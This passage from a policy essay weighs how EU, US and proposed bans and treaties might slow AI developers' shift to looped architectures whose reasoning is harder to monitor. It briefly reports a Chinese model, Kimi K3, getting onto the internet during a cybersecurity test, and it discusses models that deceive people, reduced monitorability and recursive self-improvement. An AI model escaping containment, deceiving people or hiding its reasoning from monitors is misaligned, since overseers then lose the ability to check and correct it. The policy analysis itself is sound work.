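| Recurrence from token to token, as in Xiong and colleagues' design | 10¹³ | At most 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
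| Hybrid that reaches the same loss with 35% fewer tokens | 6.5 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | No |

A compute threshold therefore catches looped models because they take more computing power to train, but it misses designs that get more out of the same computing power. The hybrid in the last row is further from the threshold than the ordinary transformer it matches. A developer could also bring the looped model back under the threshold by training it on 5.5 trillion tokens. Because the threshold counts only training, it would miss any loops a developer added afterward.

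The threshold matters even less for the largest developers. Once a model exceeds 10²⁵, tripling its compute adds no duties, so the Act gives developers already above the threshold no reason to avoid loops.

A government could also limit the supply of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Scarce computing power would make loops less attractive, because they use so much of it, and would favor efficient designs, including hybrids. A limit could therefore slow capability gains overall while pushing developers toward some of the more expressive architectures.

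### What developers must tell the EU's AI Office

The AI Act also requires developers to document each general-purpose model, including its architecture, parameter count and main design choices. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can ask for the documents. As Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, the Office has also been able to run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since August 2, 2026. Those measures can go as far as withdrawing a model from the European market.

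Most leading developers try to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. For a model that poses systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that outlines the model's architecture. The report should also cover developments that change the wider risks. The Code's examples include new architectures that materially improve capability or efficiency, and a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read.

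A looped model with less readable reasoning could fit both examples. The Code is therefore more relevant to recurrence than a compute threshold is, and it requires signatories to do part of what the 2025 paper on monitorability requested. Constantin points out that in Europe the report has a named recipient.

OpenAI signed the Code and in July 2026 published an account of how its practices fit the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). It released Astra a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI's public safety report has a long section on monitorability, and InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the reported decline in monitorability as substantial. But the Model Report is a separate document that goes to the AI Office. It isn't publicly known whether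 OpenAI filed one for Astra, or whether any filing mentioned recurrence.

The Code's wording leaves OpenAI some discretion. Martino Lena's main criticism is that developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. OpenAI could argue that a model whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't have a new architecture. It would find it harder to argue that the fall in monitorability was irrelevant, because it published the results.

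The duty to report also sets no limit. As Martino Lena notes, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and to have developers explain each decision without dictating it.

Reporting could slow a move to recurrence only if the AI Office acted on what it learned. It could start by requesting architectural details and using them to calculate opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research wants companies to disclose voluntarily. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents is less useful here because it applies only after something has gone wrong, and perhaps not in every case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that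 future incidents may not be.

### US control over releases

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, treats the result as licensing in practice.

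The 19-day withdrawal shows that a government can take a leading model off the market quickly, without a new law. This counts against the strongest version of the no-brake premise, that nobody can stop a determined company. But the withdrawal was shorter than OpenAI's pauses combined, and keeping a model from customers doesn't undo its training.

The framework is hard to assess because the White House has not published it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that it covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. The framework reportedly exempted open-weight models, though the administration soon considered including them. Such an exemption would leave out Huginn and Ouro, two of the most studied looped models.

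The rules on internal use could be counterproductive. The government reportedly encourages companies to share a model only when it is nearly ready for release, and the company's employees can't use the model once it has been shared. John Schulman of Thinking Machines pointed out that companies might respond by running earlier, less safe versions internally. A company could use a deeply recurrent model for its own research for months before anyone in government saw it.

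Britain depends on companies' cooperation as well. Martino Lena mentions that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later it committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

Controls on release also come too late to have much influence on architecture, because the developer has already chosen the design and paid for the training by the time testers get a model. Officials could still discourage recurrence by repeatedly delaying models whose reasoning they couldn't read. That would require the government to test for readable reasoning, and outsiders can't tell whether it does because the framework is secret.

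### A proposed ban based on traits

On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, it would permanently ban two kinds of system:

- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
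- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The sponsors present this partly as enforcing promises that companies already made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as saying they would halt or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. Sanders and Casar think none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. The pauses in August and September are some evidence against that view, but they also show why the sponsors want a regulator to decide when a pause ends.

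The widest part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. From Reason's account and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the ability to:

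- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

None of these capabilities is defined by a model's architecture, so the ban would allow a looped transformer too weak to have any of them and prohibit an ordinary transformer that could automate research. It would still slow the leading companies' move to more expressive models, because it would stop them from building stronger models of any kind.

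The bill's requirement for plans before development could affect architecture more directly. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit these plans to the new department and then get its approval before public deployment. A regulator who saw a design before training could calculate its depth and object while it was still easy to change. Neither the EU threshold nor the US framework lets officials do this.

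Reason mainly objects that the bill's definitions are vague and already cover models in use. It says people could argue over what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

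The sponsors could answer that they mean to stop the companies now at the frontier, so the definition should cover those companies' models. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. The new department could also write more precise rules with help from its scientific advisers, as regulators often do, but this is a weaker answer when a person can go to prison for misjudging a phrase like "could lead to". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

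A less drastic bill would have the government study these traits before banning anything. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a proposal for the Department of Energy to evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Officials would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and could consider nationalization. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity.

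### Restricting research itself

In early November Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's role in research. Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he referred to the broader bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

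Drafting the ban would be difficult because AI agents already do much of the research work at companies like OpenAI. A law could forbid agents from doing any of this work, cap their share of it, or forbid only research that runs without human direction. The strictest version would slow all AI research, including the search for new architectures. The loosest might change very little, because a few people can still design a recurrent model without agents.

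Some proposals would restrict the research no matter who does it. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The treaty addresses the weakness of compute thresholds more directly than the other proposals, because it would also ban research that moves toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A design that needs far less computing power could fall under that ban, since it would let someone train a dangerous model with too few chips for inspectors to notice.

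One objection to restricting research is that people can hide it. Based on Cai and colleagues' figures, adding recurrence to their existing model took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/25,000 of the EU threshold. A small team could run such an experiment on rented chips, and the resulting idea might fit on a page. Even the Soviet biological weapons program, which needed far more people and equipment, stayed largely hidden for years.

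Research is harder to hide when developers want to use the idea in a leading model. Huginn's failed training runs suggest that a company would need large experiments to get a new design working. Those take many chips and many people, any of whom might talk, as someone did about Astra. A research ban would therefore do little to prevent discoveries but more to keep them out of the largest models. Unlike a compute limit, it would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, including work that might make models safer or cheaper.

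### Competition with China

Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Some company leaders have said they would support a pause on the same condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause on similar terms.

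This objection is serious for any long pause. It is weaker against a rule on one kind of architecture or a delay of some months, particularly if Trump is right that the United States leads "by a lot". Transformer cites a think tank's estimate that China could close the gap in computing power in 24 to 36 months, which suggests that the lead is significant but temporary.

China may have its own reasons to want limits. Transformer reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that Chinese officials were increasingly worried that Anthropic's Mythos could be used as a weapon. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements, which Representative Casar compares to Cold War agreements in Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a smaller first step, an agreement with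 China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each side can see. As Clark reports in *Import AI 468*, economists at MIT and Columbia studied this in a paper called *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two companies improve a technology, and each improvement raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits for good. Neither company knows whether the other is rational enough to stop if its rival stops. The results depend on how likely each thinks that is:

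- With low trust, both always keep racing until the disaster happens.
- With intermediate trust, both may stop at once or both may race to disaster, depending on what each expects.
- With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring eventually helps, but stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. Until then, somewhat better monitoring can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened at intermediate levels of trust. If a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it has less reason to stop first and may prefer to wait.

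The model is about companies, but the problem is similar for countries. It suggests that an agreement on training compute has a better chance than one on algorithms, because inspectors can check compute by tracking chips but mostly can't check algorithms. It also supports the approach of the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose 23 recommendations include developing technology to verify agreements and extending the American lead to gain time. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who summarizes the recommendations, compares the present situation to a car with an accelerator and no brake. The recommendations would not slow AI by themselves, but they would give governments more ways to slow it later.

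### What the new Congress may take up

The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it acts on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold | Training compute | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Reporting to the AI Office | In use, voluntary |
| US testing framework | Release | In use, nominally voluntary and unpublished |
| Data center moratorium | Supply of compute | Proposed |
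| FRONTIER Act | Audits and public reports | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Traits and advanced development | Proposed |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Research | Casar's stated priority |
| Treaty limiting AI research | Research and compute | Suggested by researchers |

Lawmakers elsewhere are also considering bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a bill in Britain. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

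Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar will be well placed to do that. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and meet weekly with the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries.

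Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The full ban on superintelligence therefore has little chance for now, even though Fortune found employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its supporters. The FRONTIER Act looks more likely to pass. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of a larger bill, and it has sponsors from both parties, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its audits and transparency reports would not restrict any architecture, but Congress could require them to cover a model's depth and how well people can monitor its reasoning.
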